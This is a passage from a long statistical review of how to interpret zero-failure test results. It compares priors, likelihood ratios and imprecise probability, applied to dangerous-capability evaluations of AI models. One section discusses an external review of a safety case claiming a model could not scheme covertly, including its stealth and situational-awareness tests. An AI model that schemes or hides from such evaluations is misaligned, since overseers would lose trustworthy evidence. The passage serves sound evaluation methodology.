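Winkler and colleagues first try symmetric priors, Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1. After the 167 patients, the 95th percentile is 1.8% when a = 1 and approaches zero as a shrinks. With only 20 patients, it would be 13.3% when a = 1. Statisticians have defended several of these priors as noninformative, but Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis cannot be called objective when it depends so heavily on which one is chosen. They add that every symmetric prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent.

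This last objection has less force in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that can do a task may well succeed on most attempts, so high success rates are not absurd before testing. A clean result rules them out anyway, and how probability is spread over the remaining low rates depends on the shape of the prior near zero.

For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suggest building a prior from two judgements. The analyst might set the mean at 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and be 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. They fit Beta(0.042, 27.96) to these judgements, which is like having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95th percentile to 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% from the rule of three. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary a + b,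 the number of patients the prior is worth, from 1 to 5,000, the posterior 95th percentile changes a good deal but never exceeds 0.4%.

However, more than one value of a fits those two judgements. Beta(0.224, 149) also has a mean of 0.15% and puts 95% of its probability below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, its mean is 0.071%, more than three times the mean under the first prior. After 0 failures in 1,000 trials, the probability that the rate is above 0.1% is 4.8% under this prior and 0.9% under the first.

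A third judgement, the median, would separate the two priors. Under Beta(0.042, 27.96), there is an even chance that the new agent harms fewer than about 1 in 700 million patients. A doctor would be unlikely to believe that about the successor to a drug that harms 15 in 10,000. Under Beta(0.224, 149), the median is about 1 in 5,000, which is easier to accept. The mean and an upper percentile of an informative prior can look sensible while *a* is far too small, so anyone using such a prior should also check what it implies about very low rates.

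The paper's other main example is the newborn for whom the rule-of-three bound gave only about a 2% chance of a metabolic disorder. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects 99.9% of cases, so the baby's chance of having it depends on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were zero, like the observed rate, the baby would certainly have the disorder.

Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. After 13,000 correct negatives, the posterior is Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000. The chance that the baby has the disorder is then 5.3%, almost three times the figure from the cautious bound.

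A cautious bound could mislead in the same way when a system monitors an AI model's conversations. If the monitor has never raised a false alarm and then flags something, an analyst who assumes a pessimistically high false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the flag.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is better to be candid than conservative. In their view, analysts should use all the information they have in the prior, avoid deliberately pessimistic inputs, and report the whole posterior distribution, because different decisions require different summaries of it. For example, a parent deciding what to do about a positive test needs the posterior mean, while a hospital deciding whether to screen a whole population needs the full distribution.

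The answer still depends on a, even when experts are open about their prior. If the experts had preferred Beta(0.5, 499.5), which has the same mean as Beta(1, 999), the chance that the baby had the disorder would have been 9.7% instead of 5.3%.

### The defence of the uniform prior

In August 2002, *The American Statistician* published R. H. Browne's comment on Winkler and colleagues, with a reply by Winkler. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) later defended one default prior at length in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors: The Case of Zero Events*.

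As Kerman summarises it, they criticise any prior in which a or b is less than 1, especially when it is close to zero. They show by example that such priors can influence the posterior too much. The density of a beta prior with a below 1 rises to infinity as p approaches zero, and a result of zero failures also favours values of p near zero. Together they make the analyst more confident in a very low failure rate than the trials alone would justify. This criticism applies mildly to the Jeffreys prior and severely to Beta(0.042, 27.96), unless good evidence supports the small a.

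In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians compare default priors with the rule of three. Among the common choices, only the uniform prior and Arnold Zellner's prior, which is also nearly flat close to zero, agree with the rule. The statisticians count this in favour of the uniform prior.

The agreement has practical value because the confidence bound behind the rule of three is guaranteed to fall below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. A model that fails in 0.2% of trials has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. When that happens, an analyst using the Jeffreys prior will report a 95th percentile of 0.192%, slightly below the true rate. The Jeffreys limit is therefore too low 13.5% of the time for this model, well over the allowed 5%. The uniform prior's limit of 0.299% is never too low for the same model.

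Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, extends the argument to tests with more than two possible outcomes. He finds that a newer prior, which its proposers called "overall objective", is inadequate when some outcomes have zero counts. He sees no need to depart from the uniform prior, which Jeffreys proposed for that model.

According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys came to see default priors as conventions, like units of measurement, that scientists could settle by international agreement. On this view, the uniform prior needs only to be fixed in advance and widely understood, even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Kass and Wasserman themselves warn against trusting any default when samples are small relative to the number of quantities being estimated. A result with no failures can pose a similar problem even after many trials, because there are no failures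 from which to estimate the rate.

The strongest criticism of the uniform prior from people who favor default priors is that it overestimates the failure rate. Kerman calculates that after one failure in a very large number of trials, the uniform prior gives a 74% chance that the true rate is above the observed one. Overestimating the rate may be acceptable for a release decision. It becomes a problem when someone uses the result in a further calculation, as in the newborn example, where a higher rate made the danger look smaller.

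These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Tuyl and colleagues' uniform prior is a good standard for reporting because it lets readers compare results from different tests and roughly preserves the frequentist guarantee. Winkler and colleagues' approach is better for making a particular decision, provided the analyst can defend the value of a. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a small a, and nobody can detect a bad choice from the clean result alone, so the analyst has to defend the value with other evidence.

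### What other fields chose

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants often have to estimate the failure rate of a pump or valve that has never failed, and they commonly use the Jeffreys prior. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) describe both this prior and upper confidence limits as pessimistic choices. They consider data from similar equipment more accurate in many cases, and note that even a few observed failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the prior.

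A compromise in this field is the "constrained noninformative" prior. The engineer supplies a mean, based on generic data or judgement, and a mathematical rule determines the most spread-out distribution with that mean. When the mean is small, the result is close to a beta distribution with a = 0.5. For a mean of 0.15%, that is about Beta(0.5, 333), which gives an estimate of 0.038% after 1,000 clean trials. The Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior has the same mean but gives 0.004%. Because the rule sets the value of a, the engineer can't reach a very low estimate through an unexamined choice of shape.

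Researchers on automated driving have found the Jeffreys prior too generous. Betschinske and colleagues note that several analysts use it to calculate how far a test fleet must drive, but object that it gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does, contrary to the principle of treating all rates alike. A flat prior gives the same required distance as the usual calculation. Switching to Jeffreys would shorten the required incident-free distance by about 36% at 95% probability. Nuclear engineers can call the same prior pessimistic because they compare it with data from similar equipment, whereas the driving researchers compare it with a flat prior.

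Radiation laboratories face this problem when a detector records no counts. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and instead derived upper limits from several uniform and reference priors.

AI evaluation has no settled practice for choosing a prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian methods for scoring language models, uses the uniform prior as a conservative and reproducible starting point. It suggests that priors based on past runs or expert opinion could reduce the number of trials needed, but warns that researchers must choose and report them carefully to avoid hidden bias.

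In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations with unreleased models to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. They wanted to compare predicted and actual rates as ratios, which is impossible if either is zero, so they replaced each observed rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. They stated this formula in their preregistration and explained that the uniform prior's version, (K + 1)/(N + 2), adds twice as many pseudo-counts.

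For a misbehaviour that never appears in 100,000 simulated conversations, their formula predicts a rate of 1 in 200,000, while the uniform prior would predict 1 in 100,000. The difference is unimportant if the aim is to keep a ratio finite, but it matters more if someone reads the prediction as a measured rate and multiplies it by hundreds of millions of conversations. With a baseline method that Williams and colleagues used, the unsafe count for extremism was zero for all three earlier models, and only the smoothing kept the logarithms finite.

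An analyst may not need an exact prior to make a decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. Suppose the company in the running example releases a model if there is less than a 5% chance that p exceeds 0.1%. With b small, 1,000 clean trials are enough for release only if a is below about 0.19. If the company's experts agree that a should be at least 0.3, the model needs more testing, and if they can show that a is below 0.1, it passes. If they find values on both sides of 0.19 plausible, the 1,000 trials don't settle whether to release the model.

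## From "rarely" to "cannot": how far a clean result shifts the odds

An analyst using any of the priors in the last section could never conclude that a model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. A beta prior spreads its probability smoothly over the failure rates between 0 and 1, so an interval such as 0 to 0.1% has some probability, but a single value, including zero, has none. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the result, so a hypothesis that starts with no probability still has none after any number of clean trials.

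### Universal claims and smooth priors

Philosophers know this difficulty as part of the problem of induction, which asks how a finite number of observations can support a claim about every case. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) traces the problem through Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace put a uniform prior on the chance of a sunrise. After n days with no exception, the probability of another sunrise is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.99% after 10,000 days, but the probability that the sun will rise every day forever is exactly zero. Likewise, an evaluator with a uniform prior and 1,000 clean trials can be 99.9% sure that the next trial will be clean, yet she gives zero probability to the claim that the model never fails.

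The philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918 that the same trouble arises with a finite number of cases. Suppose people will use a model 10 million times, and an analyst considers every possible number of failures equally probable. If the first 1,000 uses produce no failures, the probability of no failures in all 10 million is 1,001 divided by 10,000,001, or about 0.01%. To be even half sure, she would have to watch half of the uses without seeing a failure. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) recounts how this result, which Harold Jeffreys called preposterous, prompted him and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to look for an answer. They proposed giving a general law some probability of its own before the data come in, regardless of how many cases it covers.

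### Putting probability on zero itself

In an evaluation, the general law is that the model's failure rate, p, is zero. The analyst gives this hypothesis a prior probability θ, called a point mass at zero, and gives the remaining 1 − θ to the alternative, p > 0.

If p is zero, a clean result is certain. If p is above zero, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which the analyst averages over the failure rates that the alternative allows, weighting each by its probability. Call this average M. Bayes' rule then gives

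probability of zero after a clean result = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × M)

A clean result multiplies by M the odds that the model sometimes fails. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published this formula in 1932, and Etz and Wagenmakers argue that his paper may have led Jeffreys to develop his significance tests. In a 1983 interview, Jeffreys named putting half the probability on zero as his main contribution to statistics.

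Suppose an analyst starts with 50% belief that the failure rate is zero, then sees 0 failures in 1,000 trials. If the alternative spreads its probability uniformly over all failure rates, M is 1/(n + 1), or 1/1,001, and belief in zero rises to 99.9%. If the alternative is a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, M is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.905, and belief in zero rises only to 52.5%. The table adds other alternatives, including the priors from the last section.

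| Alternative to zero | Chance of 0 in 1,000 under the alternative | Belief in zero after the test, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Log-flat, from 1 in a million upwards | 46% | 69% |
| Informative, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 86% | 54% |
| Exactly 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| Exactly 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 52.5% |
| Exactly 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 50.2% |

The choice of alternative matters even more for an analyst who starts out sceptical. If she gives a 1% prior probability to a failure rate of zero, a clean result raises that probability to 91% when the alternative is a uniform distribution over failure rates, but to only 1.1% when the alternative is a rate of 1 in 10,000.

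The uniform alternative produces such high confidence because it puts most of its probability on high failure rates, which a thousand clean trials rule out. The more often an assessor expects an imperfect system to fail, the more a clean result reassures him. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the extreme case: if the only alternative to a perfect system is one that always fails, a single success proves that the system is perfect.

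The uniform prior is among the more cautious of the common defaults when analysts use it to bound the failure rate, but as the alternative to a rate of zero, it favors "cannot" more than any other row in the table. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* makes the point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and particular data. A developer who wants to say "cannot" could choose a uniform alternative, describe it as assuming nothing, and report a 99.9% probability that the failure rate is zero.

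### Where the point mass comes from

Costa accepts the arithmetic in Jeffreys's method but calls θ, the probability placed on the law, "an assumption, not a deduction". The data cannot supply θ. Costa also cites Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give an empirical claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change it. A smooth prior breaks this rule by giving "never fails" a probability of 0. An analyst who wants the test to change the probability of that claim has to choose a θ above 0 and defend it.

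One rival proposal avoids θ and instead defines a quantity called confidence, which is 1 for the general law as long as every observation agrees with the law and drops to 0 at the first exception. Costa objects that this is a rule for when to act as if the law were true and gives no reason to believe it. The formula also gives full confidence after a single clean trial, which is far too little evidence to clear a model.

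One of Haldane's own examples shows how a point mass can mislead. He suggested two claims that might deserve one: that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Very large samples had turned up no exception to either. In late 1931, within weeks of Haldane submitting the paper, the chemist Harold Urey found deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so the earlier samples had contained it, but nobody had examined them with a method that could detect it.

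A failure rate of exactly zero may not make sense for a language model. The model generates text by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a list of probabilities. At ordinary settings few of these are exactly zero, so almost any text has a minute chance of appearing. "Cannot" therefore has to mean that the failure rate is too low to matter. Strigini and Povyakalo use a similar idea for software, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". Since nobody can be certain that even a long-serving program has no faults, they assign the probability to a failure rate very close to zero instead of exactly zero. This hardly affects the calculation for 1,000 trials, because a model that fails once in a billion trials would pass all 1,000 of them 99.9999% of the time. Over 10 million uses, the same model would have about a 1% chance of failing at least once.

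### The probability of perfection

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and aircraft controls have studied θ for decades under the name "probability of perfection". They call software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why it is attractive to show that a system probably cannot fail, rather than that it rarely fails. If θ is the probability that a system is perfect, meaning that it cannot fail, then its chance of never failing is at least θ however long it runs. Their example is an airliner type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. Even if engineers showed that a critical system fails on average only once in 10 million flights, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one failure over that period.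 If they instead showed that the system is 90% likely to be perfect, that chance would be at most 10%.

Such a claim leaves open what happens if the software is not perfect. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have exposed it. They therefore recommend testing even when the argument for perfection is good.

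They consider a high probability of perfection plausible in only a few situations, such as when a program does something very simple, like comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or when a formal proof rules out one specific kind of misbehaviour. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, likewise apply the idea only to a component with "extreme simplicity and extensive analysis". In their design, that component backs up a more complicated one, and either can bring the system to a safe state. If the backup is 90% likely to be perfect, the probability that the whole system fails on a given occasion is at most a tenth of the main component's. A large language model is nothing like that backup, so a high θ for an AI model would need a different justification.

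How much can testing add to θ? Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an assessor who can state only two things: the probability θ that the software is perfect, and the probability x that its failure rate is above some value y. Many priors fit those two judgements. The one that gives the lowest belief in perfection after a clean result puts probability x at y and all the rest of the alternative's probability immediately above zero, where no test can distinguish it from perfection. Belief in perfection after n clean tests is then

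θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

An assessor might start with a 50% chance that the model cannot fail and a 1% chance that its failure rate is above 0.1%. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it cannot fail would rise to 50.3%. An infinite number of clean tests would raise it only to 50.5%, because they would rule out the high failure rates but not the ones just above zero.

Zhao and colleagues thought this too pessimistic to be useful, so they looked for priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. They argue that someone might well believe a program has a 50% chance of being perfect, but would hardly believe it has a 20% chance of failing at a rate of exactly 0.1234. They therefore excluded point masses anywhere except zero. As an illustration, they gave the rest of the prior a beta distribution, then also excluded beta distributions with a or b below 1. The table gives the lowest belief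 in perfection that each set of assumptions allows, starting from 50%.

| What the assessor assumes about imperfect software | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a failure rate above 0.1%, nothing else | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| The same, with a beta distribution | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| The same, with a and b at least 1 | 55.7% | 78.1% | 96.4% |
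| It always fails at a rate of 0.1% or more | 73.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption in the last row as unreasonable. Strigini and Povyakalo explain that it is very hard to support because an experiment in which an unlikely event doesn't occur can hardly show that the event is impossible.

In the third row, nearly all of the gain comes from requiring a to be at least 1. With a below 1, so much of the prior lies close to zero that clean tests do little to separate perfect software from nearly perfect software. Zhao and colleagues exclude such priors as unreasonable. But if engineers have built and checked a program very carefully, any fault they missed probably causes failures only rarely, and a prior with a below 1 describes that belief quite well. Zhao and colleagues also expect that a regulator might reject a beta distribution as too restrictive.

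### Separating the evidence from the belief

Developers and their critics will rarely agree on θ, but they can still agree on the likelihood ratio. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 compared with a rate of zero, that ratio is 0.37 after 1,000 clean trials, whatever odds each side starts from.

The separation is complete only when both hypotheses are exact failure rates. If the alternative is a range of rates, the likelihood ratio is M, which depends on how the analyst spreads probability over the range. M is 0.001 for the uniform alternative and 0.86 for the informative one. If a report gives only the likelihood ratio, readers don't have to agree on θ, but they can still disagree about the alternative, which caused the difference between 99.9% and 52.5%.

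Agreeing on the numbers can be hard, as a real claim of inability shows. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence was that the model did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, its knowledge of its own circumstances. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) weighed each piece of evidence by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked robust stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment.

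Barrett and colleagues declined to publish likelihood ratios because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to realise it had to edit a configuration file. Some of the stealth results also had competing explanations. A model could fail a long task that called for strategic rule-breaking because it was bad at planning. Such a failure is about as probable if the model is capable of stealth as if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

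### Kaur's evidential ceiling

When the hypotheses are simple enough, evaluators can calculate the ratio before the test. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a budget of trials. She calculates separate ceilings for evidence of danger and evidence of safety, because a test may be able to provide much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the budget allows. Relabelling or summarising the answers afterwards cannot raise the ceiling.

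If the risky model fails at rate p_u and the safer one at rate p_s, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

By default, Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u, on the grounds that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. Her main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The table converts her figures from bits to likelihood ratios. Ratios below 1 favour the safer model, and ratios above 1 favour the risky one.

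| Risky rate (safer rate is half) | 0 failures in 520 | 1 failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If a risky model fails 1% of the time, a clean result cuts the odds that the tested model is risky to about a fourteenth of what they were, but if it fails only 0.01% of the time, the odds barely change. When failures are rare, a single failure roughly doubles the odds, because the risky model is twice as likely as the safer one to produce it.

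Kaur also calculates the rate at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. Write r for the safer rate divided by the risky one, so that r = 0.5 here. When p is small, a clean result changes the logarithm of the odds by about −np(1 − r). One failure changes it by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). These are equal in size and opposite in direction when

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

This crossing rate is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.07% for 1,000 trials. Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure, for example 1.4 times as strong at 1%.

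That example is easy to misread because at 1%, both a clean result and a single failure favour the safer model. In 520 trials, a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three. Kaur notes that a single failure favours the safer model at every rate above twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27% here. The range in which a failure counts against the model but a clean result outweighs it is only 0.13% to 0.27%, much narrower than the headline claim suggests.

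The same approximation gives a boundary below which testing cannot help much. Suppose testers can afford at most N trials and want a clean result to multiply the odds of risk by τ (tau) or less. This is possible only if the risky rate is above about

−ln(τ) / (N(1 − r))

With a budget of 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1 failure in 72,000 trials. Kaur argues that for any rarer danger, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not say that any particular biological or chemical danger lies below the boundary.

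The boundary applies to independent trials that each provide very little evidence, and a skilled red team could do better. If a campaign would draw a failure from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, then one clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.11. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to match this at a risky rate of 0.1%. Testers would first have to measure the 90% figure on a model known to have the capability.

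### Changing the pair of hypotheses

Kaur's results depend on comparing a failure rate with half of itself, and a different comparison would change how far the same clean result shifts the odds. After 0 failures in 1,000 trials, the likelihood ratio for a risky rate of 0.1% is 0.61 against a safer rate of 0.05%, 0.37 against a rate of zero, and 0.90 against a rate of 0.09%. The test therefore cuts the odds of the risky rate by about 40% in the first comparison and by about 10% in the last.

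If the safer hypothesis is a failure rate of zero, the boundary halves to about 1 in 144,000 for the same budget and aim. There is no longer a crossing rate, because one genuine failure proves that the failure rate is not zero, which is stronger evidence than any number of clean trials. Kaur's finding that a clean result can be the stronger evidence therefore holds only when the safer model also sometimes fails.

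She considers the capability question separately. If the scoring procedure wrongly reports a failure with probability ε, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%. She writes that a clean result multiplies those odds by about 1, regardless of the number of trials, n. This is true only when a capable model's failure rate is far below 1/n. If a capable model fails once in 10,000 trials, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.90 after 1,000 trials but by 0.00005 after 100,000.

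The right pair of rates to compare depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one can compare a rate with half that rate. For a release decision, it makes more sense to compare a rate at which the company would hold the model back with one at which it would release it. To claim that a model cannot do something, an evaluator needs to compare a rate of zero, or close to it, with a defensible estimate of how often a capable model would fail. Someone has to choose the pair before the test, and that choice affects the answer the way a prior does.

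### Costs, prior odds and the number of trials

How small the likelihood ratio has to be depends on the costs of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing a risky model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is risky are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the test has to achieve

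likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a delay and starts from even odds. The clean result must then bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.01. The table's second column gives Kaur's figures for how many clean trials this takes, and the other columns apply the same formula to different safer rates.

| Risky rate | Safer rate is half | Safer rate is a tenth | Safer rate is zero |
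|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 509 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 5,115 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 51,166 | 46,050 |

A thousand clean trials would satisfy this regulator if the risky rate is 1%, whichever safer rate she chooses, but would fall far short if the risky rate is 0.1% or 0.01%.

Prior odds and costs enter the formula in the same way, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect on the number of trials needed. In Kaur's comparison at 1%, that change adds or removes about 457 trials. A regulator who starts at odds of 10 to 1 that the model is risky needs 1,372 clean trials instead of 915. One who starts at 1 to 10 needs 458, and one who starts at 1 to 100 would release the model without testing. At a risky rate of 0.01%, each factor of ten adds or removes about 46,000 trials, so a company could reduce its testing far more by arguing for a favourable prior than by any improvement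 in how it runs the tests.

Kaur keeps L at 100 for all three failure rates, but a model that fails once in 10,000 uses causes a hundredth as many failures as one that fails once in 100. If the harm per failure and the loss from a delay stay the same, L should fall from 100 to 10 to 1 as the risky rate falls from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%. Starting from even odds, the regulator would then need 915 trials at 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and none at 0.01%. Keeping L at 100 means assuming that each of the rarer failures is up to 100 times as harmful. That may be reasonable when the rare failure is usable help with a biological weapon and the common one is a rude reply, but the regulator has to argue for it separately.

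## Using a set of priors instead of one

Each calculation so far starts from a single prior, and after zero failures the choice of prior can decide the answer. With imprecise probability, an evaluator who can't defend one prior over another can update each prior in a set on the test results and report the lowest and highest resulting probabilities.

### Lower and upper probabilities

In Coolen and Utkin's *Imprecise Reliability*, the lower probability of an event reflects the evidence for it. The upper probability reflects the evidence against it, because it is 1 minus the lower probability that the event does not happen. If the two are equal, they are an ordinary probability. A lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 mean that the analyst knows nothing about the event.

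The lower and upper probabilities can also be read as prices for a bet that pays $1 if the model fails on the next trial. The lower probability is the most the analyst would pay for the bet, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. An analyst with a single prior has to name one price at which she would either buy or sell, which is hard to do when she has seen little of the model's behavior.

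A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that under any symmetric prior, the probability of a failure on the next trial is 50% before testing and still 50% after 100 failures and 100 non-failures. Yet the analyst has gone from knowing nothing about the failure rate to knowing it well. With a set of priors, the interval can run from 0 to 100% before the test and from 49.8% to 50.2% after it.

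### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The best-known set of priors is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. The model handles any number of outcomes, but an evaluation has only two, failure and non-failure, so the set consists of beta priors.

In this model the analyst fixes only the sum of the two pseudo-counts, s = a + b, and lets a take every value between 0 and s. After n clean trials, the prior with a imagined failures puts the probability of a failure on the next trial at a/(n + s). That is lowest as a approaches 0 and highest as a approaches s, so

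0 ≤ probability that the next trial fails ≤ s/(n + s)

Bernard interprets s as a number of extra trials whose results nobody has seen. The lower limit assumes that none of them failed, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. Before the test n is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 100% whatever the value of s. Walley recommended an s of 1 or 2, which give these ranges after 1,000 clean trials:

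| s | Probability that the next trial fails | 95th percentile of p | Chance that p is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.0999% | 0 to 0.299% | 0 to 37% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1996% | 0 to 0.473% | 0 to 74% |

The most pessimistic prior with s = 1 is Beta(1, 0), which gives exactly the frequentist 95% bound. With s = 2 it is Beta(2, 0), and after zero failures in n trials the posterior's 95th percentile is about 4.7/n. Testers would get the same bound from the frequentist formula if they ran one more trial and it failed.

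At s = 1, the set of priors reproduces both limits of the frequentist's two-sided interval. The set's extremes are Beta(1, 0), which matches the upper limit, and Beta(0, 1), which matches the lower. No single prior can match both. Bernard recounts that in 1964 the statistician A. R. Thatcher met the same difficulty with predictions about future trials and suggested that statisticians might stop restricting themselves to a single prior.

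Walley later showed that the limits with s = 1 keep a frequentist guarantee under any "monotone" stopping rule. A rule is monotone if a tester who would stop at some count of failures and non-failures would also stop if either count were one higher. A plan to run exactly 1,000 trials is monotone. A plan to stop after 299 trials without a failure, but continue to 473 if there has been one, is not, because the extra failure makes the tester continue. Using a set of priors therefore doesn't remove the problem of extending a test after a bad result.

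The set does solve one problem with default priors, which is that the estimate depends on how many kinds of failure the testers define. Suppose they define ten kinds and put a uniform prior on the eleven possible outcomes, including non-failure. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the next trial produces a failure of some kind is 10/1,011, or 0.99%. With a uniform prior on just failure and non-failure, it is 0.10%. The first estimate is about ten times higher only because the testers divided the failures more finely. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the interval is 0 to s/(n + s) however they divide the failures, which was one of Walley's main reasons for proposing the model.

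### Prediction without a prior

The statistician Frank Coolen and several co-authors developed nonparametric predictive inference, which uses no prior and no failure rate. It predicts future trials directly and assumes only that the tested and future trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Trials can be placed on a line by how close the model came to failing, with failures lying beyond some unknown point. All 1,000 tested trials lie on the safe side of that point. The next trial is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ordering, so it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of coming closer to failure than every tested trial. It could be a failure only in that case, and we can't tell from the data whether it would be. After n trials without a failure, the probability of a failure on the next trial therefore lies between 0 and 1/(n + 1), as in the imprecise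 Dirichlet model with s = 1.

The same reasoning applies to any number m of future trials. The most extreme of all n + m trials is one of the future ones with probability m/(n + m), and this is the upper probability of at least one failure in those m trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is 50%.

Coolen (2006), in *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures*, applies the method to failure rates. The lower estimate is zero, and the upper estimate depends on how long the system has run without failing and how far ahead the analyst is looking. In the running example, the upper estimate for the next trial is 0.100% per trial. Over the next 1,000 trials, a 50% chance of no failure corresponds to a constant rate of 0.069% per trial. Coolen suggests that assessors predict future failures directly instead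 of first converting the data into a rate.

The method can also help when a test finds failures but none of one particular kind. Coolen and Utkin give the example of a product with 200 recorded failures of five different kinds. The upper probability that the next failure will be of some new kind is 5/200, or 2.5%. If the 200 failures had been of 25 kinds, it would be 12.5%, because variety among past failures suggests more kinds to come. But the upper probability that the next failure will be one of two specific new kinds that the producer named in advance is 1% in both cases. The method needs no assumption about how many kinds exist. Coolen and Augustin present this as a difference from the imprecise Dirichlet model in *Learning from multinomial data*.

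### Objections to using a set

An obvious objection is that the result still depends on a prior choice, the value of s. After 1,000 clean trials the upper limit is almost proportional to s, and an s of 10 would raise it to 0.99%. Bernard wants s to be large enough for the interval to cover the results from common default priors and confidence bounds, but small enough for the conclusions to be useful. He considers the choice unsettled. An s of 1 is enough to match the confidence bounds, but the uniform prior, with a + b = 2, belongs to the set only when s is 2.

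Still, choosing s is a weaker commitment than choosing a. Every beta prior with a no greater than s gives an estimate inside the interval, even if its b is large, as in Winkler and colleagues' Beta(0.042, 27.96). Setting s therefore means choosing the largest a that anyone needs to consider. A developer gains nothing by using a very small a, because the set already includes it and the upper limit does not depend on it.

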